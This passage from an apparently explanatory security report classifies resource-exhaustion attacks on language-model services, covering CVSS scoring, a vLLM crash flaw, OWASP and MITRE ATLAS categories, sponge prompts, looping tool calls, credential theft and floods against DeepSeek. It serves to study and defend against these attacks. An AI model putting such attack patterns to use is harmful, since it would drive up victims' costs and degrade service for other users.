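The severity scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Red Hat's preliminary score is based on an easy remote attack that needs no account and has only a low impact on availability. If that impact were high, the same flaw would score 7.5. Neither score includes the victim's bill. A flaw that raised costs without slowing the service or harming its data would have a CVSS base score of zero.

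A vulnerability record also doesn't show that anyone has attacked a real service. The scoring data for the vLLM flaw include a proof-of-concept label, which is weaker evidence than a report of an attack. The label means that someone has demonstrated the flaw or written code to do so.

Bugs that crash a server should be treated separately from attacks that exhaust its resources. CVE-2025-48942, for example, let an attacker shut down a vLLM server by sending a request with an invalid description of the output format, without having to occupy the GPU or fill the cache. An operator would see the process stop, rather than a growing queue or rising memory use. The developers fixed the bug in version 0.9.0.

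Many of the laboratory attacks described earlier would probably not receive a CVE record. If a model writes 10,000 tokens under its operator's cap of 16,384, the engine is working as configured. The operator can lower the cap, but the engine's developers have no specific bug to fix. The number of CVE records is therefore a poor measure of how exposed a service is to prompts that use excessive resources.

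### How OWASP and MITRE classify the threat

The tenth entry in the 2025 list of risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, is "Unbounded Consumption". It covers denial of service, financial loss, and copying a model through large numbers of queries. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) links the entry to two older software weaknesses, CWE-400 (uncontrolled resource consumption) and CWE-834 (excessive iteration, in which a program repeats a step too many times). The looping tool calls described earlier fit CWE-834 well.

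MITRE, the US nonprofit that maintains the catalogue of weaknesses, also publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS has separate entries for "Denial of AI Service", which aims to slow or stop a service, and "Cost Harvesting", which aims to raise the victim's costs. Sponge examples could serve either purpose. The floods against DeepSeek fit "Denial of AI Service". LLMjacking fits "Cost Harvesting" less well, because the thief wants useful output and the victim's bill is a side effect.

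These categories help organizations plan their defenses, but they group together incidents that need different responses. For example, operators can stop a credential thief by revoking the stolen key, but that does nothing about a flood of requests. An output cap limits long answers, but a thief can still send millions of short requests.

### Which attacks reach the public record

Victims usually discover credential theft through an unexpected charge, so expensive attacks are more likely to enter the public record. The Fill and Squeeze tests showed that an attack can delay everyone on a shared server at very little cost. On a commercial service, such an attack might leave only a small, fully paid bill and some complaints about slow answers. The provider might attribute the delay to ordinary demand, especially if no layer of the deployment had enough information to detect the attack.

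Providers also have reasons not to publish what they find, since a detailed explanation could worry customers and reveal how much spare capacity the provider has or which limits attackers got around. In its notice, DeepSeek told users that registration might be slow and that existing accounts still worked, but did not include the measurements an outside investigator would need.

Security companies fill some of the gap, but they see mainly what their own tools and clients show them. NSFOCUS monitors network floods, so it could detect reflection attacks on DeepSeek without seeing how many tokens DeepSeek's models were producing. Google's investigators worked on cases where a client had already found a problem. Both companies' reports are good evidence that floods and credential theft occur, but they cannot show how common resource-exhaustion attacks are by comparison.
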